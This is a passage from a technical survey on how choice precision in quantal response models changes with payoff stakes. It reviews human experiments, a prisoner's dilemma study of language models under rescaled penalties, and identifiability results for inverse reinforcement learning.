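A percentage point of winning chance is worth half a cent when the stake is 50 cents and 20 cents when it is $20. If λ per dollar were constant, sensitivity per percentage point would have risen forty-fold. It rose 2.0-fold in the easier game and 1.6-fold in the harder one. The 95 percent ranges are roughly 1.4 to 3.1 and 1.0 to 2.6, respectively, both far below forty.

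People playing the easier game with 50 cents at stake chose as if each dollar added 6.4 to their log-odds of finding the best reply. At that rate, more than 99.99 percent of those playing for $20 would have found it, but only half did.

Comparing the group where both players had high stakes with the group where both had low stakes gives ratios of 2.2 and 1.4. These differ slightly from 2.0 and 1.6 because of the opponents' reaction, which the matching scheme removes.

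Curved utility cannot reconcile constant precision with these results. Square-root utility only reduces the ratio of the stakes from 40 to about 20. Reducing it to 2.0 would require an r of about 4, almost ten times the estimates from laboratory games.

Part of the improvement came from beliefs. With more to win, people expected fewer obvious mistakes from their opponents and predicted their play more accurately. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves found that a logit model based on stated beliefs fitted choices with a mean squared error more than 40 percent lower than that of a model based on the opponents' actual play. Repeating the fit above with each group's average beliefs gives ratios of 1.9 and 1.4. This is a rough check, because individuals' beliefs varied around those averages, but it suggests that most of the increase in sensitivity came from how people responded to their beliefs.

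The harder game is another reason to compute expected payoffs before judging play. When their own stakes were raised, players moved toward action 2 and did not choose action 1 more often, although action 1 is the choice of someone who reasons all the way through and expects the opponent to do the same. Avoiding action 1 was sensible, because against the opponents these players actually faced it gave only a 34 percent chance of the prize, compared with 48 percent for action 2. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves instead interpret the lack of increase in action 1 as a limit on what incentives can achieve in a complex game.

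If precision per dollar were constant, each doubling of the stakes would raise sensitivity by 100 percent. The pooled Caltech estimates imply an increase of about 21 percent per doubling, while the model with different λs implies no increase. In the online experiment, the increase per doubling was about 14 percent in the easier game and 10 percent in the harder one.

### Studies that found no effect

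In *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games*, Pulford, Colman and Loomes (2018) gave 94 people in Leicester 12 different games with three or four actions each. Half played for payoffs of up to £5 and the other half for payoffs five times as large. Each person made one choice per game and saw no results between games. At the end, one randomly chosen game determined payment, which averaged £3.44 in the low-stakes group and £17.45 in the high-stakes group.

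The choices in the two groups did not differ significantly in any of the 12 games. With only 47 people in each group, the test might just have been too weak to detect a difference. We can check by working out what constant precision would have implied.

If both groups expected the same play from their opponents, multiplying every payoff by five multiplies every log-odds by five, so we can predict the high-stakes choices without knowing what the payoffs were worth to the players. In one game, for example, the low-stakes players chose the four actions 11, 9, 22 and 5 times. Multiplying their log-odds by five predicts that about 45 of the 47 high-stakes players would choose the third action, but 21 did.

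The same pattern holds across the experiment. On average across the games in Pulford and colleagues' table, the low-stakes group chose its most popular action 54 percent of the time. If precision had stayed constant, that action's share would have risen to about 87 percent at the higher stakes, but it was actually 51 percent. The prediction is rough because the calculation also magnifies sampling error in the low-stakes choices, but the 36-point gap is too large for sampling error to explain.

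However, this calculation treats all the variety of choices within a group as noise, and some of that variety may come from lasting differences between people. If 60 percent of players care only about their own earnings and choose one action, while the rest care about the total for both players and choose another, the split stays at 60 to 40 whatever the stakes, even if everyone is perfectly precise.

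Players' own ratings give some support to this reading. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with "maximizing the total payoff to both me and the other person" was 5.5 and 5.9 in the two groups, while average agreement with having chosen at random was only 1.3 and 1.5. The experiment therefore shows that the group's choices did not become more uniform as stakes rose, but it can't show that each person's precision per pound fell. The same caution applies to the online experiment, where each person made only one paid choice. It applies less to the Caltech games, where the same students chose repeatedly and McKelvey and colleagues could estimate how much people differed.

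Pulford and colleagues favor an explanation based on effort. They cite Moffatt's estimate, from risky choices without an opponent, that the elasticity of decision time with respect to incentives was 0.028. By that estimate, raising incentives forty-fold would lengthen decisions by only 11 percent. Decisions in the online experiment lengthened by over 40 percent, but that is still only about 7 percent for each doubling of the stakes.

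An older experiment used sums that mattered more to its participants. Mookherjee and Sopher (1997), in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, had master's students at the Delhi School of Economics play win-or-lose games against the same opponent for 40 rounds. A win paid 5 rupees in one condition and 10 in the other. The students earned an average of about 150 rupees in an afternoon, when a month's room and board in a dormitory cost about 600.

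The experiment used two similar games, one with four actions per player and one with six, and ran each at two payoff scales. Twenty students took part in each of the four combinations. Every game included an action that could never do better than one of the others. If higher stakes make people more careful, they should choose that action less often when a win pays more.

Mookherjee and Sopher found that play differed substantially from equilibrium in all four games, and that the number of actions mattered but doubling the payoffs made no material difference. They also fitted logit models in which students favored actions that had earned them more in earlier rounds. Doubling the payoffs would have left the effect of an extra rupee of past earnings unchanged if λ per rupee were constant, and halved it if the students had ignored the scale. Estimates of this effect varied a good deal between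 games, and even between early and late rounds of the same game, with no clear pattern by stakes.

This is weak evidence against a small effect. If doubling the stakes raises sensitivity by 10 or 20 percent, as it did in the experiments above, 20 students per game are too few to detect the increase.

### Larger differences without larger prizes

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, found that incentives did matter, but they changed something other than the overall scale. In a stag hunt, two players do best by both taking a risky action, which pays nothing to a player who takes it alone. Let q be the probability that the other player takes the risky action. The three games in the experiment differed in how much better the risky action was than the safe one:

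50q − 40, 25q − 20 and 15q − 12.

In all three games, the risky action is the better choice only if q is above 0.8. But compared with the second game, a wrong choice costs twice as much in the first and 60 percent as much in the third. When mistakes cost more, players responded more strongly to their experience of others' play and settled into a stable pattern sooner.

Larger payoff differences led to more consistent choices in these games, as constant precision predicts. But the best payoff was 45 and the worst was 0 in every game, so people who judge differences relative to the range of payoffs would also have chosen more consistently. The Caltech experiment multiplied the differences and the range by the same factor, and players responded only slightly. Together, the results fit people who compare payoffs within a game better than people who attach a fixed weight to each cent.

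Centipede games provide some evidence in the other direction. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves cite two experiments, published in 1992 and 2003, as examples of higher stakes moving play toward the equilibrium of grabbing early. We would expect this if people became more sensitive to payoffs, but we can't tell from it by how much. Players may also grab early because they believe the other player will, or because they are reluctant to be generous when generosity is expensive.

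### Larger numbers in a language model's prompt

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of change on five language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20. Each model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 or 10, which the researchers multiplied by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They also varied the language of the prompt and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. They collected 200,000 decisions from 10,000 games.

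Rescaling the penalties substantially changed how often the five models cooperated, often in opposite directions. The average effect therefore describes none of them well, and Han and colleagues found that Grok accounted for much of it. The effect of scale also depended strongly on the language.

The models had nothing at stake, so this experiment shouldn't be treated as a measurement of precision, even though the multipliers cover a range of 100,000 to one. Only the numbers changed, whereas the online experiment with people kept the numbers the same and changed the prize. A language model may treat a penalty of 10,000 as more serious than a penalty of 10, or it may respond differently to long numbers and decimals, and the cooperation rates don't show which.

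Suppose a model treats the stated penalties as its payoffs and has a λ of 1 per point. In a single round with unscaled penalties, defecting saves it 2 points if the other player cooperates and 4 points if the other defects. The model would then cooperate about 49 percent of the time when the penalties are multiplied by 0.01, between 2 and 12 percent of the time when they are unscaled, and almost never when they are multiplied by 10. For any positive λ, cooperation should fall as the penalties grow.

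Some models did not follow that pattern. They may have expected cooperation to raise their payoffs in later rounds, in which case larger penalties could push them toward cooperating. Since each model played a copy of itself, changing the scale also changed the opponent's behavior, and therefore the payoff from cooperating. A researcher would need to know what each model expected of its opponent to tell whether cooperating had the higher expected payoff.

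The instruction to be cooperative or selfish creates a further difficulty because its effect doesn't grow with the penalties. If it adds a fixed amount m to the value of cooperating, the log-odds of cooperation in the first round are λ(sθ + m), where s is the multiplier and θ is the value of cooperating at the original penalties. The term m resembles a money anchor, but its value in penalty points is unknown, so λ remains unidentified.

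The results also cast doubt on the formula. Under the formula, switching the instruction from selfish to cooperative shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every scale. But when no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more often after being told they were selfish, while at larger scales Claude and Gemini cooperated more often after being told they were cooperative. Feedback over ten rounds may explain some of this. More likely, the models interpreted the instruction differently depending on the numbers that came with it.

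Han and colleagues present their test as a check on the standard result that multiplying all payoffs by a positive number should not change behavior. They note that this prediction applies only if the agent cares about nothing except the stated penalties and their numerical form doesn't influence its choices. The prediction also requires that the agent make no payoff-dependent mistakes. A model that fails the test may therefore be reacting to the form of the numbers, pursuing some other goal, or making ordinary payoff-dependent mistakes.

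## Testing and relaxing the assumption of constant precision

If an analyst responds to precision per dollar falling as stakes rise by letting the noise differ freely from one game to the next, a quantal response model can fit any behavior. The proof by Haile and colleagues, which the first section illustrated with a shock to only one option, also covers shocks that share the same distribution. For example, suppose option 2 is worth $1 more than option 1, and its shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −6 and 6. Option 1's shock is the same number plus 1.2, minus 12 if the sum is above 6. Both shocks then have the same distribution, but option 1's shock is larger by 1.2 whenever the sum is not above 6. This is more than the $1 difference in value, so the person picks the worse option 90 percent of the time.

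Assuming that shocks are independent and identically distributed rules this case out, but a good fit to a single game may still be weak evidence for the model. Haile and colleagues point to a three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey had analyzed. Once λ passes a threshold, the logit rule makes one action very rare and allows almost any split between the other two, as long as a particular one of them gets at least half. An analyst who can choose λ freely will therefore fit most plausible behavior in that game.

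Comparing games restores the testable content if the invariance assumption holds, so that the noise is the same whatever the payoffs. With two actions, the probability of choosing Top is then the same increasing function of Top's payoff advantage in every game. If the advantage is Δ in one game and Δ′ in another, the probabilities P and P′ must satisfy

(Δ′ − Δ)(P′ − P) ≥ 0.

*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2018) extended this inequality to any number of actions and games and built a statistical test on it. The test works for any noise distribution but assumes that payoffs equal money. In a series of matching games, it rejected QRE for the pooled data but failed to reject it for more than half of the individual players. The column players in the Caltech experiment came close to violating the inequality, because quadrupling their prize more than tripled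 Right's advantage but they did not choose Right more often.

Haile and colleagues themselves say that invariance may be too strong, because the noise may grow with the stakes. They cite auction experiments in which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected a fixed noise distribution. But giving up the assumption entirely would allow noise to grow in exact proportion to payoff differences. Mistakes that lose a lot would then be as common as mistakes that lose a little, which contradicts the main idea of QRE.

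Two weaker assumptions still allow a test. The first is that a player's noise doesn't depend on the opponent's payoffs, though it may depend on the player's own. The analyst then compares games that differ only in the opponent's payoffs. The second is that removing an action leaves the noise on the remaining actions unchanged, so each of them must become at least as likely as before. This test changes no payments, so it works even if λ depends on the stakes. But the opponent's play has to stay the same when the action is removed, as it does, for example, when the player moves first and the opponent sees the move before responding.

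### Measuring the noise instead of assuming its shape

Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, drop both the logit rule and the assumption that payoffs equal money. They keep invariance, and they assume that players care only about their own earnings and correctly anticipate the opponent's play. Their main example is this game, with payments in euros:

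| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | m₁, 8 | 8, 16 |
| Bottom | 8, m₂ | 16, 8 |

Write p for the probability of Top and q for the probability of Left. Let F(x) be the chance that Bottom's shock exceeds Top's by less than x. Row plays Top with probability p = F(Δ), where Δ is Top's advantage in expected payoff. Inverting F turns the observed probability back into a payoff advantage:

F⁻¹(p) = a·q − b·(1 − q), with a = u(m₁) − u(8) and b = u(16) − u(8).

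The function u gives the unknown value of money to Row. The method then has four steps.

1. Hold m₁ fixed and change m₂. Column's payoffs change, so q changes. Row's payoffs don't, so a and b stay the same.
2. Record p and q for each value of m₂. The right-hand side of the equation is a straight line in q, so p changes only because Row moves along that line.
3. Set b to 1 and find a game in which p is one half. If the noise favors neither action, F⁻¹(0.5) is zero and a = (1 − q)/q. Every other game then gives one more point on the noise distribution.
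4. Repeat with a different m₁. Under invariance, the two noise distributions must agree wherever they overlap. If they don't, at least one assumption is false.

The third step has to set b to 1 because the choices don't determine it. When m₁ = 16, a equals b whatever the shape of u, so F⁻¹(p) = b(2q − 1). If Column plays Left 75 percent of the time and Row plays Top 73 percent of the time, then with b = 1 the shock difference falls below 0.5 with 73 percent probability, and with b = 2 it falls below 1 with the same probability. The noise is twice as spread out in the second case, but the fit is identical. The analyst can learn the shape of the noise from the data but not its spread, so the ambiguity between precision and payoff scale doesn't come from the logit formula.

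Hoelzemann and colleagues call this normalization innocuous, and it is for testing QRE. But comparing the noise in two people's choices would still require assuming that the step from €8 to €16 matters equally to both.

The same symmetric case removes the need to assume that the noise favors neither action. At m₁ = 16 and q = 0.5, both of Row's actions have the same expected payoff. If Row plays Top more than half the time, the excess measures a preference for Top unrelated to money.

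### Matching pennies in Vienna

Hoelzemann and colleagues ran this game with 100 students at the University of Vienna in December 2022. Each student kept one role for 200 rounds, with m₁ and m₂ changing every round. Both amounts came from the same 20 values between €10 and €48, and the experimenters covered all 400 combinations. A randomly chosen round determined each student's pay, which averaged €19.18 including a €5 attendance fee.

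The table shows the results of testing QRE under four sets of assumptions. In the pooled test, larger values mean a worse fit, and values above 12.6 reject QRE at the 5 percent level. The last column gives the share of students for whom a separate test rejected the hypothesis that they made a quantal response to their opponents' actual play.

| Payoffs | Noise | Pooled test statistic | Students rejected |
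|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to money | Logit | 245.7 | 70% |
| Unrestricted function of money | Logit | 181.5 | about 50% |
| Equal to money | Unrestricted | 94.7 | about 50% |
| Unrestricted function of money | Unrestricted | 93.8 | 30% |

The pooled data reject QRE in every row, although with unrestricted noise the model achieved over 90 percent of the possible improvement in likelihood over random choice. Relaxing the restrictions on the noise improved the pooled fit far more than relaxing those on the value of money. The students made more very small and very large errors, and fewer moderate ones, than a logistic distribution with the same variance implies. They also behaved as if the action at the top of the screen paid about €3 extra. The value of money was close to linear up to about €40.

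The 30 percent figure is probably somewhat too high. In simulations with 200 choices per player, the flexible test wrongly rejected 8 to 13 percent of true quantal responders, rather than the intended 5 percent. The usual assumptions can cause many more false rejections. When Hoelzemann and colleagues simulated QRE players with curved utility and tested them as if utility were linear, the test rejected QRE at least 94 percent of the time with 2,000 choices per role.

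The flexible model still assumes that each student's noise stays the same while m₁ or m₂ rises almost fivefold. For 70 percent of the students, there was no significant evidence against this assumption. This seems to conflict with the steep fall in λ in other experiments, but the Vienna experiment changed only one of a player's four payments, which is a weaker test of constant precision than multiplying all four would be.

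### A formula for precision that changes with the stakes

A simple way to relax constant precision is to let λ follow a power of the stakes:

λ(s) = λ₀s^(−κ).

Here s is the factor by which the experimenter multiplies all of a player's payments, and λ₀ is the precision at the original payments. (The exponent κ is unrelated to the range-normalized precision that had the same symbol in the third section.) If one option was originally worth θ dollars more than the other, its log-odds at stakes s are

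λ(s) × sθ = λ₀θ·s^(1−κ).

With κ = 0, precision is constant and quadrupling the stakes quadruples the log-odds. With κ = 0.5, quadrupling the stakes doubles the log-odds. With κ = 1, the log-odds don't change, so choice is scale-free. The formula only describes how precision changes, and different theories of noise imply different values of κ.

In one theory, controlling one's choices takes effort. Suppose a player chooses the probabilities p₁, p₂, … to maximize expected payoff minus a cost of c·Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, which is lowest when the player picks every action equally often. At the best probabilities, uⱼ − c(ln pⱼ + 1) is the same for every action, so pⱼ is proportional to exp(uⱼ/c), which is the logit rule with λ = 1/c. Multiplying the payments doesn't affect c, so κ = 0. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, credit this derivation to earlier authors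 and note that the choice of cost function is somewhat arbitrary.

In Friedman's (2020) endogenous quantal response equilibrium, players first choose their own λ, at a cost, and then play with it. In a simple case, the opponent's play is fixed and a player has two options, choosing the one worth sθ more with probability P. The marginal gain from raising λ is s²θ²P(1 − P), which at a given λ grows with s until P reaches about 92 percent. Until then, players choose a higher λ when stakes are higher, so κ is negative. The stake experiments found the opposite, even though players chose the better action much less than 92 percent of the time. A model with costly λ would need some other feature to explain those results, such as a cost that rises with the stakes.

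Costly attention gives a value in between. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, models a person who judges which of two stimuli is stronger and must exert mental effort to respond differently to nearly identical stimuli. Zhang simulated responses for rewards from 20 to 160 and fitted a curve at each reward level. From the lowest reward to the highest, the curve's steepness doubled from 7.8 to 15.8, and the share of errors that remain even when the stimulus is obvious fell from 21 percent to 1 percent. Together these changes make the log-odds at the midpoint respond 3.4 times as strongly to the stimulus. For an eightfold increase in reward, that corresponds to a κ of about 0.4, or 0.66 if we count only the steepness. As rewards become very large, Zhang's equation implies that the response grows with the square root of the reward, so κ approaches 0.5.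 Applying these values to games is speculative, because a stimulus is not a payoff difference.

*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2025) gives each game its own precision, λ. Players start at λ = 0 and repeatedly make logit responses to each other's latest choice probabilities. If play settles, they have a stable situation to learn from, and λ rises slightly. The process stops when a further increase would keep play from settling.

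In the second section's game, where Row could win 3 or 1 and Column could win 1, the process stops at λ = 1.57, where Row plays Up 67 percent of the time and Column plays Left 37 percent. If every payoff is ten times as large, it stops at λ = 0.157 with the same play, because only the product of λ and the payoffs affects the responses. So κ = 1 when everyone's payoffs are multiplied by the same factor. Compte notes that this matches the Caltech results and that a fixed λ can't explain them.

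The match is only partial, however. In an original calculation, Compte's rule predicts that Row will play Up 88 percent of the time both in the Caltech game with the original payoffs and when all payoffs quadruple, but 72 percent of the time when only Column's payoffs quadruple. The students played Up 64, 59 and 63 percent of the time in these three cases. The rule correctly predicts that multiplying all the payoffs has little effect, but it predicts too much Up and a large drop, which did not occur, when only Column's payoffs quadruple.

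### Luce's power rule

Luce's simplest rule, from the first section, makes choice probabilities proportional to payoffs. The power version raises each payoff to an exponent μ first:

P₁ = u₁^μ / (u₁^μ + u₂^μ), so ln(P₁/P₂) = μ ln(u₁/u₂).

Multiplying both payoffs by c leaves their ratio unchanged (cu₁/cu₂ = u₁/u₂), so the scale of the payoffs does not affect choice probabilities. With μ = 2, a person takes $2 over $1 with 80 percent probability, and $20 over $10 with the same probability.

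The rule can also be read as a random-utility model in which shocks multiply payoffs instead of being added to them. A person picks option 1 when u₁η₁ > u₂η₂. Taking logarithms gives ln u₁ + ln η₁ > ln u₂ + ln η₂, which is the logit model with log payoffs in place of payoffs. For two similar payoffs with average ū, the log-odds are approximately μ(u₁ − u₂)/ū. Precision per dollar is therefore about μ/ū, which is inversely proportional to the average payoff, so κ = 1.

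The analyst no longer needs to choose a payoff scale but now has to know the zero point. If the person also receives $10 for attending, the same choice becomes $12 against $11, and the probability of taking the larger amount drops from 80 to 54 percent. An experimenter who counts the attendance fee as part of the payoff will estimate a different μ from one who doesn't. If the value of x dollars is x^(1−r), the log-odds become μ(1 − r) ln(x₁/x₂), so the analyst can estimate only the product of μ and 1 − r from these choices. For example, μ = 2 with linear utility gives the same choice probabilities as μ = 4 with square-root utility.

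### What it takes to estimate κ

Write L(s) for the log-odds at stakes s. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

ln L(s) = ln(λ₀θ) + (1 − κ) ln s.

The slope of this line is 1 − κ, and its intercept contains only the product λ₀θ. Multiplying every payment therefore cannot identify λ₀, but it identifies κ if utility is linear in money and opponents' play stays the same. For example, if quadrupling the stakes raises the log-odds from 0.5 to 0.8, κ = 1 − ln(1.6)/ln(4) = 0.66. The log-odds must be clearly different from zero, because their logarithm is very sensitive to sampling error when choices are close to 50:50.

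On this measure, the pooled Caltech estimates imply a κ of about 0.7, and the model that lets λ differ between students implies about 1. The online experiment implies values between 0.8 and 0.9. All are higher than Zhang's midpoint value.

Curved utility can imitate κ, however. With the same formula for the value of money, x^(1−r), the log-odds under the logit rule grow as

s^(1−r−κ).

The data then identify only the sum r + κ. Adding a money anchor at each level of stakes doesn't separate r from κ, because with curved utility each added dollar is worth less when the other payments are large.

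The Caltech estimate of κ depends heavily on r. If r is 0.43, as in similar games, κ accounts for only about 0.3 of the pooled 0.7. The online estimate is much less sensitive to r because everyone received at least $2 whatever the stakes. At r = 0.43, κ in the easier game falls only from 0.81 to 0.77.

An experimenter can separate the two by keeping some payments fixed. The Vienna game does this, because Row always gets €8 or €16 when Column plays Right. With logit noise, Row's log-odds of playing Top are

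λ(m₁) × {[u(m₁) − u(8)]q − [u(16) − u(8)](1 − q)}.

For each m₁, the analyst can plot these log-odds against q and extend the line to q = 0, where the intercept is −λ(m₁)[u(16) − u(8)]. The difference u(16) − u(8) is the same for every m₁, so the intercept varies with m₁ only if precision does. If utility is linear and λ is 0.2 per euro when m₁ is €16, the intercept is −1.6. If raising m₁ to €48 halves the precision, the intercept becomes −0.8. Curvature in utility affects the value of m₁, but it cannot make the intercept differ across values of m₁.

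When only one payment changes, the analyst still has to choose a measure of the stakes, such as the largest payment, the average payment or the payoff range. If s is the range and κ = 1, the formula reduces to the payoff-range normalization from the third section. That normalization has the drawback that an option nobody picks can change a player's measured precision.

### Pooling people with different precision

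An estimate of a single λ for a group can also fall as the stakes rise, even if no one's precision changes. Suppose half the group has a precision of 0.2 per dollar and the other half 1.8, so the average is 1. An analyst who sees only the group's overall choices estimates λ by dividing the log-odds of those choices by the payoff difference.

| Better option is worth | Choices of the better option at λ = 0.2 | Choices at λ = 1.8 | Whole group | Pooled λ |
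|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 more | 50.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| $1 more | 55% | 86% | 70% | 0.87 |
| $4 more | 69% | 99.9% | 84% | 0.42 |
| $10 more | 88% | over 99.9% | 94% | 0.28 |

The pooled λ falls by half between $1 and $4, which an analyst would read as a κ of 0.52. At $4 the precise people make almost no mistakes, so the estimate is determined by the mistakes of the imprecise people, who make nearly all of them.

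Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proved that when people follow the logit rule with different λs, the pooled λ is below their mean in every symmetric game with two actions. It approaches the mean as the payoff difference shrinks to zero and the lowest individual λ as the difference grows. With more than two actions, the bias is common but not certain. In about 8,000 simulations, the pooled estimate was below the mean λ 93 percent of the time and was, on average, 85 percent of the mean.

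A pooled estimate of λ may be a poor guide to behavior at other stakes. In a 1972 experiment that Golman reanalyzes, 90 percent of 214 people chose an action that was always worth one point more than the alternative, which gives a pooled λ of ln 9, or about 2.2 per point. The same 90 percent could come from a group in which half the people have a λ of 1.39 and half have a λ of 461. If the experimenter divided all the payoffs by 100, the pooled λ for that group would rise from 2.2 to about 108.

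Differences between people may also explain the distribution of errors in the Vienna data. A mixture of precise and imprecise logit choosers produces many tiny errors, a few huge ones and relatively few in between, which is the pattern Hoelzemann and colleagues found. So although they rejected the logit rule for the pooled data, some individual students may still have followed it.

Estimating a separate λ for each person removes the bias but requires repeated choices from each person. In the Caltech games, allowing for differences between students raised the estimate of κ, so pooling doesn't explain the weak response to stakes.

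The online experiment is harder to defend because each person made only one paid choice. Suppose 60 percent of the players picked at random among the four actions whatever the stakes. In the easier game, their picks of the action that is always worse would make up 15 percent of all choices, which matches the share observed at $20. If the other 40 percent had a constant precision of about 2 per dollar, they would have been nearly guessing at 50 cents and much more accurate at $20. The overall response to the stakes would then be weak even though κ = 0 for everyone. This mixture fits the 50-cent choices less well, since players chose the best reply 32 percent of the time and the mixture predicts closer to 25 percent. But ruling it out properly would require the same people to choose several times at each level of stakes.

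## The same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number that designers attach to each outcome. Choosing the reward is easy in chess, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but nobody knows how to write down a good reward for scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the actions of an agent, usually a person, observed over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers used 110 million trips on Google Maps to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

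Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that this field and inverse reinforcement learning arrived at nearly the same logit formula, so both have the scale problem. Most theorems about what can be inferred from behavior set that problem aside by treating the precision as known.

### Agents whose actions have later consequences

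At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a, which earns a reward R and leads, perhaps by chance, to a next state s′. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The most common model of an imperfect agent is the Boltzmann rule:

π(a|s) is proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)).

The inverse temperature β is the precision λ of the earlier sections under another name. Q*(s,a) is the expected discounted total of rewards from taking action a in state s and then choosing the best action at every later step. It is the only function that satisfies

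Q*(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γ max_b Q*(s′,b)],

where E is the average over possible next states.

Suppose an owner has a machine that is either good or worn. Each week the owner either runs the machine, which leaves it worn, or services it, which leaves it good. Running it earns $600 if it is good and $100 if it is worn, and servicing it earns nothing. The owner counts each week's reward half as much as the previous week's (γ = 0.5) and has a β of 0.5 per $100.

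| Machine | Action | Reward ($100s) | Q* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 6 | 8 | 88% |
| Good | Service | 0 | 4 | 12% |
| Worn | Run | 1 | 3 | 38% |
| Worn | Service | 0 | 4 | 62% |

The 8 in the first row, in hundreds of dollars, is the 6 earned now plus half of the 4 that a worn machine is worth under the best plan. The log-odds of running a good machine are 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 2.

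Now multiply every reward by a positive number c. Multiplying both sides of the equation for Q* by c gives

cQ*(s,a) = E[cR(s,a,s′) + γ max_b cQ*(s′,b)],

because a positive factor can move inside the maximum. So cQ* is the optimal function for the rewards cR. An agent with these rewards and precision β/c has log-odds based on (β/c)(cQ*) = βQ*, and its policy is the same as before. If the machine earned $6,000 and $1,000 and the owner's β were 0.05 per $100, the Q* column would read 80, 40, 30 and 40, and the percentages would not change.

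A second common model is the maximum-entropy agent, which maximizes the expected discounted sum of

reward + α × (entropy of its choice probabilities).

The weight α sets how much the agent values randomness in its choices. Multiplying the rewards and α by the same c multiplies this sum by c for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. The agent's choice rule is again a logit, with β = 1/α, but its Q-function accounts for the randomness of the agent's later choices by replacing the maximum in the equation above with α ln Σ_b exp(Q(s′,b)/α). At β = 0.5 per $100, a maximum-entropy owner runs a good machine 89 percent of the time and services a worn one 59 percent of the time. Multiplying the rewards by ten and dividing β by ten leaves both percentages unchanged.

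A single agent has no opponent whose reactions could shift its incentives, so doubling the machine's earnings while β stays the same doubles the Boltzmann owner's log-odds, from 2 to 4 for running a good machine and from 0.5 to 1 for servicing a worn one. In the second section's game, by contrast, doubling everyone's payoffs made Row play the better action less often because Column's play changed.

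A maximum-entropy agent's own future behavior plays a part like the opponent's. When earnings double, this owner's log-odds of servicing a worn machine rise from 0.36 to 0.89, about two and a half times as much. The owner will make fewer mistakes later, so a good machine is worth more than twice what it was. An observer who estimated β from the ratio of these log-odds without recomputing the Q-function would think precision had risen by about a quarter.

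### What a policy reveals when β is known

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a given β, either a Boltzmann policy or a maximum-entropy policy determines the reward function up to two kinds of change.

The first kind is potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, each step after the first subtracts what the previous step added, so the discounted total changes only by −Φ of the starting state. That change is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the choice. With Φ = 4 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one, the four rewards in the table become 2, −2, 1 and 2. The owner now appears to enjoy servicing a worn machine more than running it, but every choice probability is unchanged.

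The second kind is redistribution over next states. If an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, changing their rewards from 6 and 6 to 10 and 2 doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the agent considers only the average. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states the same theorems and calls β itself the temperature. Both papers hold β fixed, but their results extend easily to an unknown β, because an agent with rewards R and precision β behaves exactly like one with rewards βR and precision 1. Two pairs (R₁, β₁) and (R₂, β₂) therefore produce the same policy if and only if β₁R₁ and β₂R₂ differ only by potential shaping and redistribution. If β is unknown but positive, the policy determines R up to potential shaping, redistribution and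 positive scaling.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a problem with n states and k actions per state has nk rewards, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state's potential. The machine has four rewards and two observed probabilities, so two numbers are free when β is known and three when it isn't.

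Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes the wrong β for a Boltzmann agent still ranks all policies correctly, because the error only changes the scale of the learned reward. They also prove that no other error about the agent's choice rule is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. For example, an agent that chooses more carefully in some states than in others doesn't fit the Boltzmann rule at any single β, so the observer may rank some policies wrongly. The observer will still find the best policy as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

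Skalse and Abate show that a choice rule cannot be scale-free, like those in the previous section, and also continuous unless it ignores rewards entirely. Suppose a continuous rule gives the same policy for R and for cR at every positive c. As c shrinks toward zero, continuity requires that policy to equal the policy for a reward of zero everywhere. This holds for every R, so the policy never depends on the rewards. Luce's power rule avoids this only because it is undefined when all payoffs are zero.

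### Losing even the sign

The results so far require β to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that kind of requirement. They split a person's behavior into a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged, just as reversing the signs of λ and the payoffs did in the second section. Any reward function fits any behavior if the observer is free to choose the planner.

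Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity won't rule out such explanations, because the reversed pair takes only slightly longer to describe than the original. Watching the person in more environments may not help either. The observer has to assume something about people that behavior alone can't show, such as that β is positive.

The reversal is exact for a maximum-entropy agent, because the policy that maximizes the original sum also minimizes the sum with the signs of the rewards and α changed. The Boltzmann rule needs a small adjustment, because an agent with a negative β still computes Q* as if its later choices would be optimal. The owner's behavior fits β = −0.5 with rewards of −6.5 for running a good machine, −1.5 for running a worn one, and −2 for servicing either. Under these rewards, the action the owner takes 88 percent of the time with a good machine, running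 it, is the worst one available.

### Watching more agents or more environments

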